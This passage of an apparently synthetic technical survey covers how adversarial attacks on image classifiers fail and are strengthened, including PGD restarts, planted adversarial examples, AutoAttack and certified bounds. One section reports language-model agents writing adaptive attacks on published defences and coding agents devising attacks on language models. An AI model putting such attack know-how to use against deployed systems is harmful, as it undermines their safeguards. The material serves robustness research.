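The strongest evidence for trusting restarts comes from an experiment by Mądry and colleagues. They took five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and ran PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points around each, continuing every run until the loss levelled off. They tested both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks. The final losses for each image and network were tightly bunched, with no extreme outliers.

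The runs ended at different points. These endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Along the line between two endpoints, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack that uses only gradients will find much better maxima than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. The results for their MNIST network are consistent with this, since its accuracy was 94.0% under an attack with a different loss and 93.2% under PGD with the same number of steps and a single start.

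By the rule of three, fewer than about 0.003% of starts around each image lead to an outlier. Few evaluations use enough starts to support a bound nearly this low. Yet the losses would also bunch together if a much higher maximum existed and no run had reached it. If reaching it required each of five coordinates to start in the right tenth of its range, there would be a 37% chance that all 100,000 starts missed it. With six such coordinates, the chance would be 90%.

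The sample is also small, at five images. Even if they were chosen at random and none had a hidden higher maximum, up to 45% of all images could still have one, by the exact form of the rule of three at 95% confidence.

Runs that reach similar losses can also differ in whether they succeed. On the MNIST network, 20 starts with 100 steps fooled the network on 2.5% more of the test images than a single start. For those images, some runs crossed the decision boundary and others did not. When the best losses lie near the boundary, a small difference between runs can decide whether the attack succeeds.

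The conjecture is about what gradient-based attackers can find, so it could be true even if many inputs had adversarial examples that such attackers never reach. Mądry and colleagues compare this to cryptography, which defines security against attackers with limited computing power. But the cryptographic definition covers every efficient algorithm, while theirs covers only gradient-based methods, so an attacker who used a different kind of search could still succeed.

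### Networks trained to hide adversarial examples

Testing restarts directly requires a network with an adversarial example whose location is already known. Zhou, Shen and colleagues trained 26 such networks for *SoundnessBench* (2024, revised 2025). They used the networks to test verifiers and found bugs in three, but the networks also show how much a strong attack can miss.

Zhou and colleagues used synthetic inputs with 10, 25 or 75 coordinates drawn at random from [−1, 1], and randomly assigned each input one of two labels. The perturbation set was an l-infinity ball with ε = 0.2 or 0.5. For each network, they chose ten inputs and planted one adversarial example near each. Each planted example differed from the original input by 98% to 100% of ε in every coordinate, so it lay close to a corner of the ball. They also included ten inputs with no planted example.

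They trained each network on the sum of two losses,

L = L_planted + L_adv.

The first makes the network misclassify the planted points. For each point it equals

max(0, s_right − s_wrong + 0.01),

where s_wrong is the score of the chosen wrong class at the planted point and s_right is the score of the correct class that it has to beat. This loss falls to zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, so training has no reason to increase the lead further. Zhou and colleagues found that a large lead made the planted examples easier for attacks to find.

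The second loss is a form of adversarial training. In each epoch, PGD with up to 150 restarts and 150 steps searches for input changes that raise the loss, and the network trains to classify the altered inputs correctly. The two losses conflict, because correcting one altered input can undo the correction of another. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained on the altered inputs from the latest 300 epochs together. This removes the errors that PGD finds, while the first loss preserves the planted ones.

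After training, the networks misclassified all 260 planted points. Zhou and colleagues then attacked the networks with PGD, using 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack. They counted a planted example as hidden only if the network classified the original input correctly and none of the attacks found any adversarial example around it. Of the 260 planted examples, 206 (79%) met both conditions. For each of these, the rule of three would put p below about 0.3% for this PGD attack, but an adversarial example exists.

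The planted points are very close to the decision boundary, which helps explain the failures. For two of the networks, Zhou and colleagues estimated the distance from each planted point to the nearest correctly classified input. The average was 0.00026 for a convolutional network with ε = 0.5 and 0.00073 for a vision transformer with ε = 0.2. They made these estimates with PGD, so the true distances may be smaller.

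The number of corners may matter too. PGD with sign steps pushes most coordinates to the edge of their range, so its runs tend to end at or near corners. A ball has about 34 million corners in 25 dimensions and about 4 × 10^22 in 75 dimensions, but 1,000 runs can end at no more than 1,000 of them. Even a planted point's corner may not be an adversarial example, because on the convolutional network the point could be up to 0.01 from its corner in each coordinate, far more than the average distance from a planted point to the boundary.

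These results show that a very strong attack can miss adversarial examples, but they don't indicate how often this happens in ordinary networks. Zhou and colleagues built the networks to defeat PGD and kept only the cases where this worked. Hiding the examples also took special effort. In tests on one architecture, training only on the altered inputs from the current epoch, as ordinary adversarial training does, hid none of the planted examples. With the limit on the wrong class's lead, an average of 5.8 to 10 out of ten examples stayed hidden, but removing it reduced the average to at most 1.2.

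Other attacks could also find some of the 206. On one network, the verifier α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples for between 56% and 67% of the hidden cases, depending on its random seed. Zhou and colleagues attribute the variation to the random starts of the verifier's own PGD attack. As with the step sizes in network A, one version of PGD may find an example that another misses.

Two annual verification contests have since used new problems of this kind. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen et al., 2025) reports results on 50 problems, all with planted counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50, NeuralSAT for 30 and CORA for none.

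The 2026 contest included 60 new problems, only some of which had planted counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of them and a newer tool, Vibecheck, for 39. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed the problems, which may have given it an advantage. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches with PGD alone, found none for these problems, but it found as many as α,β-CROWN on the contest's CIFAR-100 networks.

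## Finding out why an attack failed, and making it stronger

An attack can fail even when many adversarial examples exist. The gradient may be zero or misleading, the steps may be too long, or the attack may leave out part of the defence. These faults have different symptoms, and most of them can be fixed.

| Reason the attack finds nothing | Symptom | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial example exists | Every attack fails and no check reveals a fault | Try to compute a certificate, since no attack can confirm this | None needed |
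| Poor local maximum | Runs with different starts or losses disagree | Add starts and target classes, and remove the limit on ε | Change the loss or the search method |
| Vanishing gradient | The loss is close to zero at the original input | Count the zero entries in the gradient | Rescale the scores, or use a loss that ignores their scale |
| Non-differentiable part | The gradient is zero or undefined | Compute the gradient through the whole defence | Use a smooth substitute when computing the gradient |
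| Random or jagged loss | The loss differs sharply between neighbouring points | Compare the loss at many points close together | Average the gradient over random draws |
| Bad step size or too few steps | The loss is still rising at the last step, or the run cycles | Double the number of steps and vary their size | Take more steps, or adapt their size during the run |
| Attack ignores part of the defence | The altered inputs fool a simplified network only | Run the full defence on them | Include every part of the defence in the loss |

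Gradient masking occurs when a network still has adversarial examples but its gradients do not help an attack find them. The gradients may vanish, not exist or point in useless directions. Designers of defences often cause gradient masking by accident.

### Checks that suit any defence

As a check, Carlini and colleagues recommend raising ε until the attack breaks every input. A larger ε allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so accuracy under a competent attack cannot rise as ε grows. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 per pixel can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The network gives that grey image a single label, so with equally common classes no network can beat random guessing at ε = 0.5. If accuracy under attack is higher than that, the attack is faulty.

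In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) removed the limit on ε for six published defences. The allowed set then contained images of every class, but the attacks still failed on between two and ten of the ten images tried for each defence. The researchers call all six evaluations unreliable. These failures show that the attack gets stuck, but not that it missed an adversarial example at the original ε of 8/255.

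Gradients are extra information, so an attack that uses them should do at least as well as one that doesn't. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend also running attacks that use only the network's outputs, and comparing the results image by image. They suggest trying a few hundred thousand random points for each of about a hundred images, and testing adversarial examples made for a similar but undefended network. If any of these methods finds adversarial examples for images where PGD fails, gradient masking is the likely reason. The comparison is less informative for defences that randomise their computations, because these also defeat most gradient-free attacks.

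Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested gradient-based attacks and random search on k-winners-take-all, a CIFAR-10 defence with discontinuous activation functions. A gradient-based attack reduced its accuracy to 31.27%, but random search reduced it to 20.44%. Random search was also the strongest single attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks they tested. One of these, an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues, kept 88.56% accuracy under random search and 90.57% under two variants of PGD. Following gradients may therefore make an attack slightly weaker even on a network whose robustness has held up.

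If an attack already runs for enough steps, doubling the number should make no difference. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though they cite a case that needed a million. They also warn that a completely ineffective defence could probably pass every check they list.

### Gradients that vanish

PGD can lose its direction when a network is very confident. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

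∇L = Σ p_i (∇f_i − ∇f_y), with the sum over all wrong classes i,

where p_i is the probability that the network assigns to class i, calculated as exp(f_i) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. If the correct class leads its only rival by 17, p_i is about 4 × 10^−8. Single-precision arithmetic then rounds the loss to exactly zero, and the computed gradient may be inaccurate or zero as well. Sign steps ignore the size of the gradient, but they can't recover a direction that rounding has destroyed.

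A network can have this problem without being any more robust. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no prediction, but it turns a lead of 0.2 into a lead of 20. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 network in which almost every entry of the gradient was zero. PGD was ineffective against it until they divided the scores by a constant. The network's accuracy was 81.30% on unaltered images, 79.67% under a PGD variant that used cross-entropy, and only 41.16% under a variant whose loss does not depend on the scale of the scores.

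Gradients also vanish in networks that were not designed as defences. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) measured three sources of error in ordinarily trained networks and found that near-zero loss was usually the largest. They address this by aiming the attack at the second most likely class instead of only away from the correct one. On one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 4/255, this lowered accuracy from 6.26% to 0.10% under PGD and from 28.66% to 9.93% under the one-step FGSM.

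Such errors can distort comparisons between networks. In one of Lee and Chandrakasan's experiments, PGD made a network look 10.14 percentage points more robust than a version one sixteenth as wide. The difference shrank to 0.41 points after they corrected for near-zero loss and for non-differentiable parts.

### Parts without a useful gradient

Some defences compress each image as a JPEG file before the network processes it. Compression involves rounding, and a rounding function is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient is either zero or undefined. Athalye and colleagues attacked such defences with a method called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to compute the scores, but replaces the compression step with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. If the compressed image is close to the original, the substitute can be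 the identity function, whose output equals its input.

ReLU units cause a milder version of the problem. The gradient reflects only the units that are on at the current point, and a step can switch units on or off. Lee and Chandrakasan found that a single FGSM step at ε = 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLU units in one network and changed the result of 20.60% of the max-pooling units, which pass on the largest of a group of values. They replaced both kinds of unit with smooth functions when computing the gradient. This lowered one network's accuracy under FGSM by ten points. It usually lowered accuracy under PGD by well under one point, because PGD's short steps switch fewer units.

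When a defence applies random changes to its input, a single gradient describes only one random draw. Expectation over Transformation (EoT) addresses this by averaging the gradient over many draws before each step. Averaging the gradient over random points near the current input can also smooth a loss that is jagged but not random. Using 20 draws takes 20 times as many gradient computations.

The remaining source of error that Lee and Chandrakasan identified was slow progress. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with an excessive penalty on large weights and attacked it with five steps of PGD. It kept 7.11% accuracy, compared with 0.12% for a network trained without the penalty. After 100 steps, accuracy was below 0.1% and the apparent advantage was gone. They also improved the starting point, using two extra gradients to estimate the direction in which the gradient changes fastest and starting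 PGD from a point in that direction. Within the same budget of five gradient computations, this lowered accuracy to 4.82%, and another method based on curvature lowered it to 3.60%.

### Automatic warnings and the record of broken defences

Pintor and colleagues turned the known symptoms of a failed attack into six automatic indicators. Before the attack, a program checks a few images for gradients that are zero or undefined. It also compares the loss at each image with the loss at 100 random points within a distance of 0.001, and reports a jagged loss if the average difference is at least 10%. After the attack, it reports an unfinished search if the last ten steps accounted for at least 1% of the total improvement in the best loss. The remaining indicators detect adversarial examples that the attack found and then discarded, inputs that fool a simplified network but not the full defence,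 and attacks that fail even with no limit on ε.

The PGD implementations in four widely used attack libraries returned only the last point of a run, so they could discard adversarial examples found earlier in the run. The original attack on the k-winners-take-all defense discarded valid adversarial examples for 23% of the images.

Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on defences whose original evaluations they already knew to be wrong. They attacked 100 test images per defence, first as in the original evaluation and then with its faults fixed.

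| Defence | Main faults in the original attack | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Vanishing gradient | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Jagged loss, discarded successes, unfinished search | 67% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | Random loss, discarded successes, unfinished search | 32% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble of networks | Only ten steps | 48% | 0% |
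| Detector of adversarial examples | Steps too small, unfinished search | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attack ignored the compression | 74% | 1% |
| Network with a rejection class | Unfinished search, runs stuck in the rejection class | 75% | 3% |

Athalye and colleagues had already broken the random transformations in 2018, in work that overturned seven defences from one conference. Tramèr and colleagues had broken thirteen defences in 2020, including k-winners-take-all, the ensemble and the detector. They studied each defence and designed an attack to suit it, which is called an adaptive attack. According to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), later analyses have shown more than thirty published defences to be ineffective.

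Adversarial training is the main exception. In Pintor and colleagues' tests, PGD left an adversarially trained network with 48% accuracy, and none of the indicators detected a fault. They caution that this result, like passing a set of software tests, rules out only known problems. A stronger attack could still lower the accuracy.

### Planting an adversarial example to test the attack

An attack's failure is more informative if we know that the attack can find adversarial examples in a similar network. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) test whether it can by modifying the defended network, for each test image, so that an adversarial example certainly exists.

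1. Keep every layer of the network except the last.
2. Draw random points well inside the perturbation set and at least one point on its boundary.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the original image and the inner points and the other for the boundary points. Skip the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network. Every boundary point is now an adversarial example, so a good attack should find one.
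5. Try about as many random points as the attack used, to check that the task isn't too easy.

An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven failed. Two of those eleven defences had not yet been broken. For one of them, the original attack found an adversarial example in only 4% of the modified networks, because a programming error let the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After the researchers fixed the error and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test perfectly, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

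The other unbroken defence used a detector, which the original attack had ignored. An attack that aimed to fool the classifier and the detector together scored 99% on the test and lowered accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Both evaluations that passed the test were still faulty. One attacked the network's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test can't reveal this fault because the modified network classifies every original image correctly. For the other evaluation, the test was too easy, and random points alone succeeded more than 75% of the time.

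The test can also be too hard. Training the new layer with its decision boundary closer to the planted points leaves less room for adversarial examples, so weaker attacks succeed less often. Four improved attacks failed the test even though they had broken the defences. Zimmermann and colleagues consider passing the test necessary but not sufficient for a credible evaluation. An attack that finds randomly placed examples may still miss ones that training has hidden, as PGD did in the networks of Zhou and colleagues.

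Robust accuracy is an average, so it can also hide weaknesses. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a robust accuracy of 90% gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack, and proposes an audit that searches for them.

### Adaptive steps and a rescaled margin

Croce and Hein set out to remove the settings that attackers have to tune by hand. Their method, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size based on the run's progress, so the user chooses only the number of steps.

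1. Start with a step size of 2ε, which can cross the whole l-infinity ball.
2. Move as in PGD, but combine three quarters of the new step with one quarter of the previous movement.
3. Stop at fixed checkpoints, which in a run of 100 steps come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size did not change at the last checkpoint.
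4. After each halving, continue from the best point so far.

The halving rule stops the cycle in network A, where steps of 0.1 alternated between 0.85 and 0.95. Neither point is better than the other, so the rule would reduce the step to 0.05, and the next step would land on the adversarial example at 0.9. But the rule would not help a run that starts at 0, which would still go left and end at −1.

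Croce and Hein also replaced the cross-entropy loss. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides the margin function by a measure of the spread of the scores:

DLR(x') = g(x') / (f_(1) − f_(3)),

where f_(1) and f_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores at x'. If the scores are 5, 4 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −1/4, and it stays at −1/4 if we multiply every score by 100. Like g, it is positive only at misclassified points, so an attack can't prefer a correctly classified point to an adversarial example.

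On 43 networks, the best fixed-step version of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with the rescaled margin. Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.00% and 48.53%, respectively. Changing the loss therefore lowered accuracy more than changing the step rule. The plain margin g did nearly as well as the rescaled one on average, but was up to 21 points worse on individual networks.

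The rescaled margin can also fail, because its denominator approaches zero when all the scores are similar. Pintor and colleagues found this on the network with a rejection class, whose accuracy under Auto-PGD was 20% with the rescaled margin and 2% with cross-entropy.

### One run per wrong class

The margin function compares the correct class with whichever wrong class scores highest at the current point. A run may therefore get stuck at a local maximum while following one wrong class, when it could have succeeded with another. A targeted run avoids this by fixing a wrong class t in advance and maximizing f_t − f_y throughout, again divided by a measure of spread.

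Croce and Hein compared targeted runs for the nine highest-scoring wrong classes with five untargeted runs from random starts. The targeted runs reduced accuracy further on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The largest difference was on a network with 48.41% accuracy under the untargeted runs and 35.93% under the targeted ones. The comparison somewhat favours targeting, which had nine runs instead of five. Even with fewer runs, the untargeted attack did better on most of the MNIST networks.

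Nine targets cover every wrong class in CIFAR-10, but ImageNet has a thousand classes, so an attack with nine targets leaves most of them untried. An attacker can also combine targeting with the more varied starting points described in the previous section.

### Random search and the AutoAttack suite

No single attack was reliable on every network, so Croce and Hein combined four of them into a suite called AutoAttack:

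- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for one run of 100 steps;
- Auto-PGD with the targeted rescaled margin, for 100 steps against each of nine wrong classes;
- FAB, an attack that uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes an error, also for 100 steps against each of nine classes;
- Square Attack, a random search that evaluates the network up to 5,000 times.

Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that improve its loss. It never computes a gradient, so a vanishing gradient or a non-differentiable part does not stop it. An input counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. The table shows the remaining accuracy of four networks.

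| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted margin | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| CIFAR-10, near-zero gradients | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
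| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |

Against k-winners-take-all, FAB did not break any image that the network had classified correctly. The suite still broke more images than any single attack in it, because the other attacks succeeded on different images.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defences that don't use randomness. It found a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one network, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and by more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, it came within 0.03 points of the original figure, which had taken 180 restarts of 200 steps each. The targeted margin attack was the most dependable component. It was never more than 12 points worse than the best attack on the same network, while the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points worse.

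AutoAttack is recommended as a minimum test, because a fixed suite of attacks can't adapt to a new defence. By averaging the gradient over 2,000 nearby points, Pintor and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the k-winners-take-all defence to 9% on their 100 images, about half the accuracy it kept under AutoAttack. For the defence that compresses images, they could run Auto-PGD only against the undefended network. Those attack images left the full defence with 51% or 70% accuracy, depending on the loss, while an attack that included the compression left it with 1%.

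How well an attack works depends on its implementation as well as its algorithm. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) presents AttackBench, which ranks implementations of gradient-based attacks under identical conditions so that evaluators can choose the most effective one.

### Searching over patterns of active units

Gradient steps and random search both search over inputs directly. An attack can instead search over the linear regions of a ReLU network, each with its own pattern of units that are on or off. Croce and Hein's 2018 attack does this, which makes it less sensitive to tricks that spoil the gradient.

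Branch and bound searches the perturbation set systematically. It splits the set according to whether a chosen unit is on or off, and computes an upper bound on g for each part. A part whose bound is below zero contains no adversarial example, so the search drops it and splits the others further. To find adversarial examples during the search, the verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) tests the real network at the points where the simplified network reaches its bound.

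Network A needs only two splits. If we replace each of its first two ReLU terms with a straight line that lies above it, and drop the last term because it is never positive, we get the upper bound g(x) ≤ 0.6 + 0.8x on [−1, 1]. This bound is highest at x = 1, where it equals 1.4, but g(1) is actually −1, so x = 1 is not an adversarial example.

The first split divides the inputs at x = 0.8. On the left part, the same method gives a bound of −0.2, so the search discards that part, including the point where PGD got stuck. On the right part, the bound is again 1.4 at x = 1, so the search splits it at x = 0.9. Between 0.8 and 0.9 the network is exactly linear, with g(x) = −1 + 12(x − 0.8), so the bound is exact. The maximum there is 0.2 at x = 0.9, and this input is the adversarial example that PGD misses when it starts from 0.

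Zhang and colleagues (2022) developed an attack from this method in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*. A large network has far too many on–off patterns for an attack to examine them all, so the order in which it explores them matters. If the search stops early, the parts it has not examined may still contain adversarial examples.

### Attacks written by AI agents

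Adaptive attacks take expert work, and researchers have begun to automate it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues gave language-model agents the code for 51 implementations of published image-classifier defences and for 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. A defence counts as broken if the agent's altered images reduce its accuracy to less than half its original value.

The most successful setup divides the work into four tasks. The agent writes a program that runs the defence, makes that program differentiable, takes a single gradient step to check that the direction is useful, and extends the step to a full PGD attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the published code in the first version of the benchmark, completed the first task for 31 of the 51 implementations, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11.

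Many of the failures were cases of gradient masking. In one, the agent replaced a missing gradient with the sum of the input pixels, which gave PGD a value to use but no useful direction. Old software was another obstacle. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

Scores had risen by July 2025. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that an ensemble of agents broke 37% of the published implementations and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. Agents have also begun to invent attacks that outperform existing ones. Those devised by coding agents in *Claudini* (2026) beat more than 30 existing methods, though the targets were language models, not image classifiers.

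### Why a stronger attack raises only the lower bound

However many attacks we combine, the highest value of g they find is only a lower bound on g\*. A stronger attack may raise this bound, but it doesn't show how far above it g\* lies. If the bound rises from −0.3 to −0.1, attacked accuracy doesn't change, because the input is still unbroken. The earlier spike construction applies to any finite list of points, whether they came from a gradient, a random draw or an AI agent. Branch and bound can prove that no adversarial example exists only because it also computes upper bounds, and it does so only if those bounds eliminate every part of the set.

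An exact method had shown that one MNIST network's true robust accuracy at ε = 0.4 was 52.40%, so Lee and Chandrakasan could measure how much their improved version of PGD missed. The network's accuracy was 54.96% under ordinary PGD and 54.09% under the improved version. The improved version therefore missed adversarial examples for about 1.7% of the test images.

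## Bounding the worst case with relaxations

A relaxation covers the whole perturbation set in one calculation, whereas an attack evaluates the network one input at a time. The relaxation replaces the set of values that the network can produce with a larger set of a simpler shape, such as a box. The maximum of g over this larger set is the upper bound U, and a negative U certifies that the perturbation set contains no adversarial example.

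The larger set also contains combinations of values that no input produces, so U is too high if the maximum falls on one of them. Methods differ in how closely their sets fit the real one and how much computation they need.

### Intervals

The cheapest method is interval bound propagation, which computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every unit, one layer at a time. The bounds on the pixels come from the perturbation set. For a layer that multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b, Gowal and colleagues describe each range by its centre μ = (l + u)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2. The centres and radii after the layer are

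μ' = Wμ + b and r' = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The new bounds are μ' − r' and μ' + r'. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns the range [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In network A from the section on running PGD, the input x has centre 0 and radius 1, so the three ReLU units have the following ranges.

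| Unit | Input to the ReLU | Range before the ReLU | Range after the ReLU | Weight in g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 − x | [−0.4, 1.6] | [0, 1.6] | 0.5 |
| 2 | x − 0.8 | [−1.8, 0.2] | [0, 0.2] | 12 |
| 3 | x − 0.9 | [−1.9, 0.1] | [0, 0.1] | −24 |

After the ReLU, the centres are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.05, and each radius equals its centre. The centre of g is −1 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 12 × 0.1 − 24 × 0.05 = −0.6, and its radius is 0.4 + 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.8. The upper bound is therefore −0.6 + 2.8 = 2.2, far above the true maximum of 0.2.

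Network B has only the first unit, so its centre is −0.6, its radius is 0.4 and its upper bound is −0.2. This bound certifies that no adversarial example exists. PGD had already found a point where g = −0.2, so the bound is also exact.

The bound for A is loose because intervals don't account for all three units depending on the same x. A value of 2.2 would require unit 1 to output 1.6, which happens only at x = −1, while unit 2 outputs 0.2, which happens only at x = 1.

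The same problem arises when a verifier bounds the class scores separately. Suppose a hidden unit h ranges over [0, 1], the wrong class has the score h and the correct class has the score h + 0.2. Separate intervals allow a wrong score of 1 and a correct score of 0.2, so the bound on g is 0.8. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the subtraction of the scores into the last layer. The two copies of h then cancel, and the bound becomes −0.2, which is exact. Interval bounds still ignore the dependence between units in earlier layers, so they are usually too loose for a network that wasn't trained for them.

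### Straight lines around each ReLU

A tighter method keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. Let z be the input to a ReLU, with bounds l and u, and let y be its output. If l ≥ 0, then y = z, and if u ≤ 0, then y = 0. Such a unit is stable, and needs no approximation. If l < 0 < u, the unit is unstable, and its output satisfies three inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

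The last inequality keeps y on or below the straight line through the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Together the three inequalities enclose a triangle, the smallest convex set (one without dents or holes) that contains the graph. For l = −1 and u = 1, the last inequality is y ≤ (z + 1)/2. At z = 0 it allows an output of 0.5, although the true output is 0.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which bounds each unit with one line above and one below. The upper line is the top of the triangle. The lower line is y = az, where the slope a can be any number from 0 to 1. CROWN sets a to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

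The calculation runs backwards from the output:

1. Write g as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each unit that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each unit that has a negative weight with its lower line.
3. Rewrite the result in terms of the previous layer's units, and repeat until only the input remains.
4. Maximise the resulting linear function over the perturbation set with the formula for linear classifiers.

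In network A, the upper lines of units 1 and 2 are 0.8(1 − x) and 0.1(1 + x). Unit 3 has a negative weight and a u much smaller than |l|, so its lower line is y = 0. Substituting these gives g(x) ≤ 0.6 + 0.8x, the bound that branch and bound started from in the previous section. This bound has a maximum of 1.4, at x = 1.

The choice of slope matters. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one, and for network A this produces a bound of 2.08. A later version of CROWN, α-CROWN, searches for the best slopes, as Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*. With slope a for unit 3, the bound for network A is

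g(x) ≤ 0.6 + 0.8x − 24a(x − 0.9).

At a = 1/30 the terms in x cancel, leaving 1.32 for every x. This search may also miss the best value, but that matters less than it does for PGD because every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. A poor choice only makes the bound looser.

CROWN needs l and u for every hidden unit before it can draw the lines, so it repeats the backward calculation for each layer. For m layers of n units, the time grows in proportion to m²n³. Zhang, Weng and colleagues report that a network with more than 10,000 units took about a minute on one processor core. They also measured the largest ε at which each method could certify an image against a randomly chosen wrong class. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the average was 0.00134 with Fast-Lin and 0.00169 with CROWN, which is 26% higher and took less than twice as long to compute. Researchers usually attack CIFAR-10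 networks at an ε of 8/255, about 19 times CROWN's average.

The method also works for smooth units such as sigmoid and tanh, since it needs only a line above the curve and a line below it.

### The linear program

CROWN uses only one lower line per unit, but both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z are true. A linear program, which maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, can use both of them together with the upper line. The variables are the inputs and the outputs of every unit, and standard software finds the exact maximum.

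In network A, for any fixed x, the program sets units 1 and 2 to their upper lines and unit 3 to the larger of 0 and x − 0.9. This gives

0.6 + 0.8x − 24 max(0, x − 0.9),

which rises until x = 0.9 and then falls steeply. The maximum is 0.6 + 0.72 = 1.32, the same as with the best slope. Most of the error comes from unit 2. At x = 0.9 its true output is 0.1, but the triangle allows 0.19, and the weight of 12 turns the difference into an error of 1.08. Unit 1 contributes the remaining 0.04.

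Consider now a third network, C, which is the same as A except that its constant term is −1.3 instead of −1:

C: g(x) = −1.3 + 0.5 ReLU(0.6 − x) + 12 ReLU(x − 0.8) − 24 ReLU(x − 0.9).

Every value of g is 0.3 lower than in A, so the true maximum is −0.1, at x = 0.9, and C is robust. The bounds also fall by 0.3, but they remain positive.

| Value | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
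| PGD from x = 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| True maximum | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Linear program | 1.32 | −0.2 | 1.02 |
| CROWN | 1.4 | −0.2 | 1.1 |
| Intervals | 2.2 | −0.2 | 1.9 |
| Adversarial example exists | Yes | No | No |

For both A and C, this run of PGD finds no adversarial example and every upper bound is positive. A positive bound therefore doesn't show that an adversarial example exists.

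However, the solution of a linear program includes an input worth testing. For A, this input is x = 0.9, where g = 0.2, so the failed proof happens to produce an adversarial example. For C, the program returns the same input, but there g = −0.1 and the network classifies it correctly, so C remains undecided.

### The limit of relaxing each unit separately

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) examines how much a researcher can tighten linear bounds by choosing better slopes or a better solver. It describes a general framework for methods that relax each nonlinear unit separately, including intervals, CROWN and dual methods, which bound the maximum indirectly by optimising a set of multipliers. The paper proves that the best dual bound equals the best bound from the direct approach, so the same limit applies to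 both. For ReLU networks, this limit is the bound from the linear program with triangles, provided that l and u for every unit are also as tight as linear programs can make them.

Reaching the limit requires solving two linear programs for each hidden unit, one for l and one for u, and then another for each wrong class. Salman and colleagues estimate that a network with 10,000 units needs roughly 100,000 programs for ten images, which would take about 11 days at ten seconds each. They ran about 100 million programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 years of processor time.

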